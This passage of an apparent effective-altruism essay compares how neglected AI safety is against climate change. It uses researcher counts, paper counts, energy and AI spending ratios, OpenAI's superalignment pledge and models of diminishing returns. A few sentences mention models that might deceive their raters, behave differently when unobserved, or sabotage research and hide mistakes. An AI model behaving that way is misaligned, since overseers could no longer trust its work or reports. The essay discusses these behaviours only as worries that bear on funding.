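The main objection to McAleese's count, from an academic who works on technical safety, was that it covered people at AI safety organisations, while many researchers work on safety without belonging to one or using the label. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits the week evenly between testing language models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The count leaves that person out completely. Only about 130 of the 620 technical workers counted are in university groups.

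Conference papers suggest that the missing group is large. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Its safety category covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems, and excludes fairness and general reliability. Safety papers rose from 9 (0.3% of the total) in 2019 to 999 (8.3%) in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come.

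In the same analysis, a search found links to known safety organisations, training programmes or funders in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, but even allowing for that, more than four-fifths of the papers came from outside the recognised field.

The classification didn't score how much each paper would help to prevent a catastrophe, so outsiders may not do four-fifths of the work that matters. A student who writes one paper on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules isn't a full-time safety researcher. Safety organisations also publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, which these conferences don't include. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a field of only 1,100 people.

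The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, uses a much broader definition of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. ETO counts work on bias (such as racial bias in credit scoring), on explaining AI decisions, and on making systems work reliably on unfamiliar data. It mostly leaves out public policy, so it probably wouldn't count a proposal for an international AI treaty.

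ETO's updated data, which cover 2019 to 2024, imply a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, so there are about 56,000 safety articles in all. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The safety share is therefore a little under 3%. At the three machine-learning conferences, the share over the same six years was 1.9%, so their 8.3% in 2026 mostly reflects very fast recent growth.

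Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have the most safety articles in ETO's data, with more than 1,700 between them. None of the three is on McAleese's list.

Defenders of the neglectedness argument reply that every problem benefits from people who aren't counted as working on it. Chemists who improve phone batteries also help electric cars, and plant breeders who develop drought-resistant crops help farmers adapt to warming. If both fields benefit from such people, counting them for only one field would bias the comparison.

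The reply is right about the principle, but spillovers may add proportionally more to one field than to the other. Suppose 1,000 people work directly on AI safety and outside researchers contribute as much as another 2,000. Suppose the corresponding numbers for climate change are 100,000 and 20,000. Counting outside help then lowers the ratio of climate change work to AI safety work from 100 to 40, even though climate change gets ten times as much of that help. In general, uncounted work matters most for problems that very few people seem to work on, so it probably makes AI safety less neglected relative to climate change than the direct counts suggest.

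### What can stand in for a climate headcount?

Climate work spans so many professions that any total depends on which jobs are counted. The largest available figure is for renewable energy, which the International Renewable Energy Agency and the International Labour Organization estimate provided about 16 million jobs in 2023. Most of these workers make, install or maintain equipment. Their work cuts emissions, but comparing them with AI safety researchers has the same problem as comparing spending on solar farms with spending on research grants.

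80,000 Hours estimates that about as many people work on the main AI risks worldwide as work for the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. But much of the charity's work is protecting land and wildlife, and we can't judge the size of a whole field from the staff of one organisation.

By contrast, the author list of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is far too short to serve as a headcount. The IPCC selects a small group of experts to review the work of a much larger number. Its three main reports of 2021 and 2022 had 782 authors, fewer than McAleese's count for AI safety. The International AI Safety Report does a similar job for AI, and about 100 experts contributed to its 2025 edition, so the IPCC had about eight times as many. The organisers decide how many experts to invite, so this ratio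 is weak evidence of the two fields' relative sizes.

Research papers are the best basis for comparing the two fields, because researchers have counted them in both using broad definitions. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx, 2016) found 222,060 papers on climate change from 1980 to 2014, with the total doubling every five to six years. If that growth continued, between 350,000 and 500,000 papers appeared from 2019 to 2024. That is six to nine times the 56,000 articles on AI safety that ETO counted.

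The ratio depends heavily on the growth assumption. If climate researchers had published no more papers each year than in 2014, it would be only about three. But *A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) mapped more than 400,000 publications, which is close to what the trend predicts for the late 2010s, so the higher range is more likely.

Paper counts are an imperfect measure of how many people work on a problem. Computer scientists may publish more or fewer papers per person than ecologists, and neither count includes campaigners, civil servants or engineers who never publish. Counting authors instead of papers wouldn't solve this, because someone who contributed to a single paper would count as much as someone who spent the whole period on the subject.

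The ratio is also far below the ratio of 300 for public research budgets, partly because expensive trial plants may produce few papers. ETO also counts many AI articles by researchers who rely on general university funding, which the estimate of public spending on AI safety mostly leaves out. A broader definition of AI safety would therefore shrink the budget gap too.

With broad definitions of both fields, there are about six to nine climate papers for each AI safety paper. Counting only the AI safety papers on severe or catastrophic risks would widen the gap. If those were a fifth of ETO's articles, there would be 30 to 45 climate papers for each one. The fifth is only an illustration, and many of the climate papers have little to do with extreme risks either.

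## How do clean-to-fossil and safety-to-capabilities spending compare?

Some people argue that spending on each problem should be judged against the spending that drives that problem. They would compare clean energy with fossil fuels, and AI safety with AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful or more widely used. By this measure, work on climate change looks far better funded. The world invests about $1.80 in clean energy for every dollar in fossil fuels, but less than a cent in AI safety for every dollar that four large technology companies put into data centres and other capital projects.

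The energy ratio is fairly solid. The AI ratio depends on safety budgets that companies mostly don't publish, and it means something different.

### Clean energy against fossil fuels

IEA figures for 2024, reproduced by Abraham and colleagues, show spending of $2,031 billion outside fossil fuels and $1,201 billion on fossil fuels, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) projects about $2.2 trillion and $1.2 trillion for 2026, or 1.8 to 1. Most of the fossil fuel spending goes into supply: a little under $500 billion for oil, $330 billion for natural gas and $180 billion for coal.

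A year earlier, the IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025) projected $2.2 trillion of clean investment and $1.1 trillion of fossil investment for 2025, a ratio of 2 to 1. The apparent drop in the ratio since then may be mostly due to rounding. If the unrounded figures were $2.16 and $1.14 trillion in the earlier estimate, and $2.24 and $1.16 trillion in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9 both times. But some of the drop may be real, because investment in renewable power has fallen since 2024 and spending on gas supply is growing by more than 10% in 2026.

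A lot of the clean total isn't clean power. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) gives nearly $550 billion for electricity grids in 2026 and about $350 billion for efficiency, which together make up about 40% of the clean side. Leaving them out changes the picture:

| What counts as clean | 2024 | Ratio to fossil | 2026, projected | Ratio to fossil |
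|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the IEA includes | $2,031 billion | 1.7 | $2,200 billion | 1.8 |
| Without grids | $1,643 billion | 1.4 | $1,650 billion | 1.4 |
| Without grids or efficiency | $1,225 billion | 1.0 | $1,300 billion | 1.1 |

(For 2024, "efficiency" means efficiency and other end uses in buildings and industry, so the two years don't match exactly.)

Grid spending is harder to count as clean than efficiency spending, because grids also serve coal plants. It is also rising by nearly 20% in 2026, partly because transformers and cables cost more. Efficiency spending more clearly counts as clean, since an insulated house burns less gas. A cautious reader might therefore use a clean-to-fossil ratio of 1.4.

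The IEA also classes all investment by energy users as clean, so buying a petrol car adds nothing to the fossil total, although the car will burn fuel for years. If people bought 50 million petrol and diesel cars a year at $25,000 each, including them would add $1.25 trillion and double the fossil total. The clean total would then have to include the full price of electric cars, not just their extra cost, but electric cars are only about a quarter of new car sales.

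The clean-to-fossil ratio also varies widely by region. The IEA's regional shares for 2026 imply a ratio of about 2.5 in China, 1.6 in the United States and well over 10 in the European Union. The Middle East invests roughly three and a half times as much in fossil fuels as in clean energy.

### What companies spend on AI capabilities

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is the best-documented part of capabilities spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a regular tally of the companies' results, reports these plans for 2026:

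| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$720–740 billion** |

The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, which was 84% of their total for 2024 and implies that they spent about $250 billion that year. So they are on course to almost triple their annual spending in two years. Their spending now equals about 60% of the world's investment in fossil fuels.

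This total is too high in one way, because Amazon also builds warehouses and many data centres run ordinary websites and email. The IEA estimates that investment in data centres alone was $565 billion worldwide in 2025, more than the world invested in oil supply, but this also includes data centres that aren't used for AI.

In another way, the total is too low, because it leaves out researchers' salaries and companies elsewhere, such as the Chinese developers. It also leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend, but adding that would count some money twice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Those commitments run over years and help pay for data centres that Amazon, Google and others build and rent to Anthropic.

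The energy and AI figures also overlap. About $105 billion of the 2025 data-centre total was for energy, including power plants and grid upgrades. American data centres ordered nearly $14 billion of gas-fired generation for their own sites that year, so a little of the spending on AI capabilities is also fossil fuel investment.

Research budgets would be a fairer comparison for safety research than construction spending, but the big companies don't report their AI research spending separately. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024 and Meta about $44 billion, according to their annual reports. Those totals include work on products such as phones and headsets.

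### What companies spend on AI safety

Because there are no published budgets, the best evidence is the staff estimates given earlier. McAleese estimated 105 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Olson estimated 373 at those three and xAI (3.4% of their workforce). Converting these estimates to dollars requires further assumptions about what each person costs and how much computing power the safety teams use.

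Suppose, purely for illustration, that the four developers together spend $100 billion a year on AI research, including computing:

| Assumption | Developers' safety spending per year | Big four's capital spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 105 people at $500,000 each, with no computing costs | about $50 million | 14,000 |
| 373 people at $1 million each, and the same again for computing | about $750 million | 1,000 |
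| 3.4% of the $100 billion research budget, matching safety's share of staff | $3.4 billion | 210 |

The highest estimate is about 65 times the lowest, and nothing the companies have published rules out either. But the lowest seems implausible. It would mean that donors, who plan to give about $1.5 billion to AI safety in 2026, spend 30 times as much on the problem as the developers do. It also assumes that safety researchers at AI companies use no computing power, although many of them train and test models.

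Adding that $1.5 billion and about $150 million from governments brings total AI safety spending to between $1.7 billion and $5.1 billion. The four companies' capital spending is about 145 to 430 times that total, while the developers' assumed research budget is only about 20 to 60 times as large. The ratio therefore depends about as much on which spending is compared with safety as on the missing safety data.

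Safety budgets also leave out lost sales. A developer that holds back a model for two months to test it might lose $500 million, none of which would count as safety spending. Outsiders can't easily tell how willing a company is to accept such losses. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus downplays the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, the reason could be the company's priorities, or just that the prospectus was written for investors.

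### The 20% pledge and the one-third proposal

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about a safety budget: over four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

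The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it would have owed the team 20, or 5 a year for four years. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the end of that period, the team's share would have been 0.5%.

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues avoid that problem by tying safety to the whole budget. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, they called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and wanted this to be comparable to their funding for capabilities. The one-third is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation, and it covers more than AI safety spending as defined here because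 it includes "ethical use".

A third of the assumed $100 billion would be $33 billion a year, about ten times the highest estimate in the table and 20 times what donors and governments provide. But it would still be less than a twentieth of the four companies' capital spending. Even if every developer adopted this proposal, AI spending would look far less balanced than energy spending, where the clean-to-fossil ratio is 1.8. This suggests that the energy ratio is the wrong standard for AI.

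### When safety work also helps sales

Anyone who sets a target for safety spending has to decide what counts as safety work, and the most commercially important safety work is the hardest to classify. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they trained a language model to do what users asked. People wrote examples of good answers, then ranked answers the model produced. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to adjust the first.

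They presented this as alignment research, and it was also excellent product development. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Later that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was trained with a similar method.

Suppose a developer has a $300 million research budget. It spends $80 million on training models to follow instructions and $20 million on checking whether they behave differently when they seem to be unobserved. The company would pay for the instruction training anyway because customers want it, but hardly any customer has asked for the checks. Safety gets 7% of the budget if only the checks count, but a third if the instruction training counts too, in which case the company meets the target without changing anything it does.

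The narrower count is more useful to a donor, for the same reason that a donor shouldn't count every profitable solar farm as climate spending. The instruction training still has some safety value, because a model that reliably does what people intend is less likely to cause an accident, and this may leave less of the problem for others to solve.

People disagree about how much to discount commercial alignment work as a way to prevent catastrophe. The training method rewards answers that people like, and people can like an answer that is wrong or misleading. If models become powerful enough to deceive their raters, this training could make them look safer than they are. People who take that worry seriously will give the work little credit, while those who expect the methods to keep working as models improve will give it a lot.

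### Does everything an AI company spends count?

A more extreme view is that all of an AI company's spending is safety spending, because the company doesn't want to end the world. Alphabet's operating expenses were about $200 billion in 2022. If all of that counted, Alphabet alone would have spent hundreds of times as much as all AI safety donors combined. The view has some merit, because programmers work to make code do what they want, whether or not their job titles mention safety.

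But the rule gives absurd results when we apply it consistently. Oil companies don't want to end the world either, so their drilling would count as climate spending. So would almost all other spending, and the climate total would approach the size of the world economy, over $100 trillion a year. The rule would also count the same dollars as both safety and capabilities spending, so the ratio between the two would always be 1.

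Alphabet's managers may sincerely want to avoid an AI disaster, but the money the company spends on selling advertisements does nothing to keep a future AI system under control.

A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. If 0.1% of Alphabet's 2022 expenses did as much, dollar for dollar, to prevent an AI catastrophe as money donated for that purpose, that would amount to $200 million, not far below the total donors gave to AI safety in 2024. At 1%, it would be $2 billion. Nobody knows the right percentage, and it may be much lower than either. But AI safety is such a small field that even a tiny contribution from ordinary engineering could make the problem noticeably less neglected.

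### Why the two ratios mean different things

Clean power replaces fossil power, so the ratio of clean to fossil investment gives a rough idea of where the energy system is heading. If a utility builds a solar farm instead of a gas plant, clean investment goes up, fossil investment goes down, and the country burns less gas. But where demand for electricity is growing quickly, new solar farms may only meet the extra demand while old gas plants keep running. The ratio also leaves out old coal plants that need no new investment, however much they emit.

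AI safety work accompanies capabilities work rather than replacing it. A developer can spend another $1 billion on safety without having to train a smaller model. There is also no reason to expect safety to cost as much as capabilities, just as nobody expects an airline to spend as much on inspections as on aircraft. A good method for monitoring a model costs about the same to invent whether the model runs in one data centre or fifty. Building the other 49 would make the ratio of safety to capabilities spending much lower without creating any need for more research on monitoring. But a more capable model may need better monitoring, which could be much harder to invent. The right amount of safety spending depends on how difficult these problems are, which the ratio doesn't measure.

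Safety work can even increase capabilities spending, whereas revenue from clean energy doesn't normally fund fossil fuels. Suppose a bank refuses to let an AI system move money until it makes fewer mistakes. The developer spends $10 million on making it more reliable, the bank then pays $200 million a year to use it, and the developer puts half of that, $100 million a year, into training larger models. Whether the world is safer depends on how much the reliability work helps with the larger models.

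This effect could be especially strong if AI systems take over AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. A developer can hand over more of its research to its models if it trusts them not to sabotage the work or hide mistakes. Safety research that creates this trust might prevent a disaster, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to go slowly.

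Capabilities spending can matter to a donor, but it doesn't belong in the neglectedness score. If the four companies doubled their capital spending next year and safety budgets stayed the same, an extra $1 million would still increase AI safety spending by the same percentage. The extra data centres might make a catastrophe more likely, which would raise the problem's importance. They might also bring powerful systems sooner and leave less time to prepare, which could lower the problem's tractability. A donor who rates AI risk as large because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI would be counting that money twice by also calling AI safety more neglected because of it.

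## When does lower spending mean that the next dollar does more?

If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does 2,000 times as much good in a field with one two-thousandth of the money, other things being equal. If returns diminish more slowly, it could do less than 20 times as much good, and if they don't diminish at all, it does the same amount in both fields. We therefore can't tell from the spending gap how much more good the next dollar does in AI safety unless we also know how results depend on money.

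### Logarithmic returns

Suppose that a problem receives R dollars, and that this money does k ln R units of good. Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a constant that is larger for problems that are more important or easier to solve. Doubling the money from R to 2R adds

k ln 2R − k ln R = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

whatever R was to begin with. Going from $1 million to $2 million does as much good as going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

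The marginal return is the slope of this curve, which is the derivative of k ln R:

marginal return = k/R

If climate change receives $2,000 billion a year, AI safety receives $1 billion, and both have the same k, the next dollar does 2,000 times as much good in AI safety as in climate change.

This ratio holds only for small sums. An extra $1 billion would double AI safety spending, and the marginal return would have halved by the time it was spent. On average, each of those dollars would do about 1,400 times as much good as a dollar spent on climate work. For an extra $10 billion, the average would be about 480 times as much.

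### One problem of unknown difficulty

The case for logarithmic returns is mostly theoretical, and Owen Cotton-Barratt set it out in a series of essays in 2014. It begins with a single problem that takes D dollars to solve, where spending less than D achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts a problem as this uncertain if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D. Examples of such problems are building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

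A simple way to model this ignorance is to give every doubling of D the same probability, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose solving a problem could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion. That range contains four tenfold steps, so D has a 25% chance of being in each. Spending $100 million gives a 25% chance of success, and spending $1 billion gives 50%. Each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to that chance. The slope of the formula is 1 ÷ (z ln(y/x)), which has the same form as k/R.

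If people have spent z without solving the problem, they learn that D must be larger than z, and the next dollar's chance of solving it rises to 1 ÷ (z ln(y/z)). In the example, another $1 million has a 0.022% chance of solving the problem after $1 billion of unsuccessful work, and a 0.0043% chance after $10 billion. Ten times the spending reduces the chance only fivefold, because the field is getting close to the assumed maximum of $100 billion. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no maximum and a long tail of very expensive possibilities. The chance would then fall exactly tenfold.

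Cotton-Barratt doesn't apply this model to work that people already know how to do and only need to repeat, like giving every child a laptop. This matters a lot for the comparison with climate change because AI safety research looks like a problem of unknown difficulty, while most of the $2 trillion in climate spending pays for things like solar farms, electric cars and heat pumps, which companies already know how to make.

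### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt makes a separate argument about fields that contain many different problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

For example, suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Solving each group does the same amount of good for ten times as much money as the one before, so the total good grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

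Researchers don't always know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a naive approach in which researchers divide their resources equally among the unsolved problems. In one version there are 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of resources and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. The researchers have solved 16 problems after 200 units and 58 after 1,000. The marginal return at 1,000 units is about 1/4 of what it was at 200. If returns were logarithmic, it would be 1/5.

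The model matches logarithmic returns less closely towards the end. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on an extra unit would halve if returns were logarithmic, but in the model it falls only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems instead of 100, it falls by a factor of 1.9. The return falls more slowly in the model because researchers share their effort among fewer remaining problems, so they finish each one faster. Cotton-Barratt doubts that many real fields behave this way, since more research usually raises more questions.

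Cotton-Barratt's *Part 4* (2015) also cites some real-world data in support of logarithmic returns, covering drug approvals, quality of life and past research progress. None of these data measure what an extra dollar does in AI safety or climate work.

### How much depends on the curve

A more general formula allows returns to diminish faster or more slowly:

marginal return = c/R^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how fast the marginal return falls as R grows, and c is a constant. Returns don't diminish when η is 0 and are logarithmic when η is 1. For values in between, the total good done is proportional to R^(1−η), so at η = 0.5, doing twice the good takes four times the money.

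The effect of the curve can be isolated by assuming that c and η are the same for both problems. Importance and tractability are then equal in the sense that the two fields would have the same marginal return if they had the same budget. If climate change receives $2,000 billion and AI safety receives $1 billion, the marginal return is 2,000^η times as high in AI safety. If effective climate spending is $100 billion, the top of 80,000 Hours' discounted range from 2016, it is 100^η times as high.

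| η | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Money a field can use if funders accept projects half as good | Advantage at $2,000 billion to $1 billion | Advantage at $100 billion to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 1.6 times as much | 89,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 2 times | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times | 45 | 10 |
| 0.375 | 23% | 6.3 times | 17 | 5.6 |
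| 0 (constant) | 0% | no limit | 1 | 1 |

Spending has to double about 11 times to go from $1 billion to $2,000 billion, so a small disagreement about each doubling grows into a very large one.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 to model returns at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money mainly to health programmes in poor countries. GiveWell can fund the same programme in many places. Once the region that needs malaria nets most has enough, the next dollar buys nets for a region that needs them slightly less, so returns fall slowly. This value may not suit climate change or AI safety, and Open Philanthropy says it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. But low values aren't limited to health charities. In Cotton-Barratt's model with 100 problems, returns fall by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5.

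The table's results depend almost entirely on how quickly the marginal returns to climate spending fall. If the two fields would have equal marginal returns at $1 billion, and AI safety spending is already $1 billion, then AI safety's advantage is how far climate returns fall between $1 billion and $2,000 billion. Climate work is very broad, which is a reason to expect its returns to fall slowly. Someone who runs out of good sites for wind farms in one country can build them in another, or insulate houses instead.

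Most neglectedness comparisons use one year's spending, but Cotton-Barratt's models use all the money ever spent on a problem. Counting all past spending would widen the gap, because spending on AI safety has grown faster. If AI safety spending had doubled every year until it reached $1 billion, the total so far would be about $2 billion. If climate finance had always grown as fast as it did from 2019 to 2024, about 15% a year, its total would be about $15 trillion. The ratio would then be about 7,700. But at η = 0.375, this would raise AI safety's advantage only from 17 to 29.

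For charitable giving, the choice of curve matters less because the gap is much smaller. Climate foundations may give only five times as much as AI safety donors in 2026. That would make the next dollar in AI safety 5 times as good at η = 1, 2.2 times at η = 0.5 and 1.8 times at η = 0.375. People's estimates of the relative importance of the two problems differ by far more than these multiples do.

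### Could tractability cancel the gap?

Some defenders of the neglectedness argument think that problems don't differ enough in tractability to offset a large spending gap. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), Thomas Kwa starts with a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, for example, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars.

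At the other extreme, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Kwa says such opportunities are rarely also important and neglected. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, a 100-fold range. Differences in tractability could then cancel a 100-fold advantage, but could reduce a 2,000-fold advantage only to 20-fold.

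But Kwa assumes roughly logarithmic returns, so someone who is unsure about the curve can't rely on the argument. If η is 0.375, tractability as the ITN framework defines it rises with the budget, and climate change would score about 116 times as high on tractability as AI safety just because its budget is larger. That difference alone would be outside Kwa's range. Dividing the 2,000-fold difference in neglectedness by 116 gives the 17-fold advantage in the table.

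A commenter on Kwa's post suggested another reason to distrust comparisons of tractability, which is that people tend to define a problem as the part that remains. For example, fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, but hardly anyone would say that hunger is more than 90% solved. Defining a problem this way makes it look more tractable, because the same progress is then a larger share of the total.

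### Linear problems and leverage

Kwa accepts that some problems don't have diminishing returns, such as clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a backyard. Each tonne costs about the same to haul away, so it doesn't matter how much the owner has already spent. A commenter objected that only so many trucks fit in a yard, so costs would rise if the owner tried to clear it quickly.

Insulating houses may be similar. Suppose each house costs $10,000 to insulate and saves the same amount of gas. The next dollar then does as much good in a programme that has insulated a million houses as in one that has insulated ten. But doubling the large programme would insulate another million houses, while doubling the small one would insulate another ten, so the large programme gets a tractability score 100,000 times as high.

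*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) calls this somewhat counterintuitive. It instead splits the progress made by the next dollar into the average progress per dollar over the whole course of solving the problem and "leverage", which is how the next dollar compares with that average.

Suppose a complete solution would cost $100 billion, so each $1 billion solves 1% of the problem on average. If the next $1 billion would solve 3%, leverage, the ratio of the two, is 3. If returns are linear, leverage is always 1. If returns diminish, leverage falls as people do more of the work. Leverage can still be high in a field where a lot has already been spent, as long as some of the easy work remains.

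A donor who uses leverage has to check whether easy work remains instead of inferring it from the budget. But the donor also has to estimate the total cost of a solution, which is very hard for a problem as poorly understood as AI safety.

### Thresholds and increasing returns

Some work needs so much money that a small amount achieves almost nothing. Another commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing one, so the problem was completely neglected. Raising spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of success, but raising it from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have, because $2 million couldn't pay for distributing doses to billions of people.

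A threshold doesn't rule out logarithmic returns, since Cotton-Barratt's single problem also has one. Whether the logarithmic model fits depends on how well people know where the threshold is. The same commenter called the model an "ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for a problem you know little about. Early work can also be valuable if it attracts later money, which may bring expected returns closer to a logarithm. With COVID, large sums were obviously going to follow anyway.

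AI safety is closer to the case where nobody knows what a solution will cost. In climate policy, campaigners sometimes know what threshold they have to reach. If a carbon tax needs 51 votes and has 45, it will still fail if they win over five more legislators, but it will pass if they win over six.

Donny Feng argues that returns in many areas follow an S-curve, where early money achieves little, later money achieves much more, and returns diminish only after that. This can happen if a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, if early spending covers a large fixed cost, or if people get better at the work with practice. Feng thinks solar power is at the start of the steep part of this curve. Solar dominated the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy worldwide in the first half of 2025, but supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. In Feng's view, avoiding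 solar because it looks crowded would mean missing some of the largest gains.

Solar's low share of electricity shows only that there is a lot left to build. To show returns are increasing, Feng would need evidence that the next solar farm does more good than the last, for example by making later ones cheaper. AI safety could also follow an S-curve. If it did, and the field were still in the slow early phase, its small budget would be a disadvantage.

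Competing companies probably won't stay in a phase of increasing returns for long, because a company whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and expand until the savings run out. Charities face less of this pressure, because donors may not notice that a larger charity would do more good per dollar. A neglected field could therefore go years without growing large enough to work well. In such a field, $1 million might achieve very little, while $100 million could achieve more than 100 times as much.

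### When neglect is a warning sign

A field may have little money because there is nothing good to spend it on. One commenter on Kwa's post investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it after finding no organisations to fund. Legal barriers can have the same effect. A foreign donor might have an excellent plan for reducing air pollution in China but not be allowed to spend money on it.

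In the extreme case where all other donors were well informed and shared your values, neglectedness would give you no useful information. Those donors would move money from worse opportunities to better ones until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded. Some fields would still get much less than others, but only because they had fewer good projects.

Some large funders aim for this balance within their own budgets. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) summarises a paper by Emily Oehlsen, one of its managing directors, on how the organisation chooses causes in global health and wellbeing. Oehlsen describes two frameworks, one based on equalising marginal returns and the other on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

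Most of the $2 trillion in climate finance comes from people who aren't choosing between causes by how much good the next dollar does. A bank that lends to a solar farm hasn't compared it with AI safety research and judged the research hopeless, so the bank's absence from AI safety is very weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Charitable donors' choices are better evidence, but many climate donors probably never considered AI safety either.

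Pessimism among people who have worked on a problem should count for more. Kwa lists having no plan of attack as one reason a problem might be highly intractable. A commenter then pointed out that, according to Rob Bensinger, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, saw no promising way to attack the core problem. Other organisations evidently disagree, since they are pursuing their own research programmes. But if the pessimists are right, low spending on AI safety doesn't make the next dollar valuable.

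### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

Climate change can get a lot of money overall while some ways of dealing with it get hardly any. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues for measuring spending on each solution rather than on each problem. For example, donors and governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on finding ways to feed people if a war blocks out sunlight.

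Suppose a climate solution receives $100 million a year and could deal with 2% of the problem. Its k is then 2% of the k for climate change overall. If returns are logarithmic and everything else is equal, the next dollar does 2,000 times as much good in AI safety as in climate work overall, but only 5 times as much as in this solution. If the solution received only $20 million, the next dollar would do as much good there as in AI safety. AI safety has neglected parts too, so it would be fairer to compare the best of them with the best climate projects.

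Finding such solutions is harder than it looks. The same post cites rainforest protection as an effective climate solution that only a few organisations work on. A commenter replied that this was badly wrong, because natural solutions are among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy. *Climate Stabilization* (2026) claims that governments devote almost no capacity to stabilising the Earth's systems by means other than cutting emissions and adapting. Even if this is correct, governments may have good reasons for not pursuing those other means.

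A commenter who works in biotechnology gave an example of how a narrow category can mislead. A start-up that makes sensors from an unusual type of molecule has almost no competitors if we count only companies that use the same molecule, but many if we count all the companies that sell laboratory tests.

Any cause can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Suppose that helping any poor person does the same amount of good per dollar. Someone could still pick one person who gets no aid and call helping them a separate cause. Its budget is zero, so its neglectedness is infinite, even though helping this person does no more good than helping anyone else. Counting only the benefit to that person lowers k, but k/R is still infinite when R is zero. The logarithmic formula doesn't work for a field that has no money.

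The spending gap matters less if solutions to the same problem differ more in effectiveness than problems do. One commenter noted that GiveWell thinks cash for very poor people does roughly 100 times as much good as the same money spent in a rich country, and that malaria nets do more than 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing to help very poor people multiplies the benefit by about 100, and choosing nets over cash multiplies it by about another ten. Another commenter cited a difference of about 100 times between malaria nets and other health programmes, such as HIV drugs. If climate projects vary that much, an excellent one could be better than an average AI safety project, even if AI safety is the better field on average.

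### Estimating the good done directly

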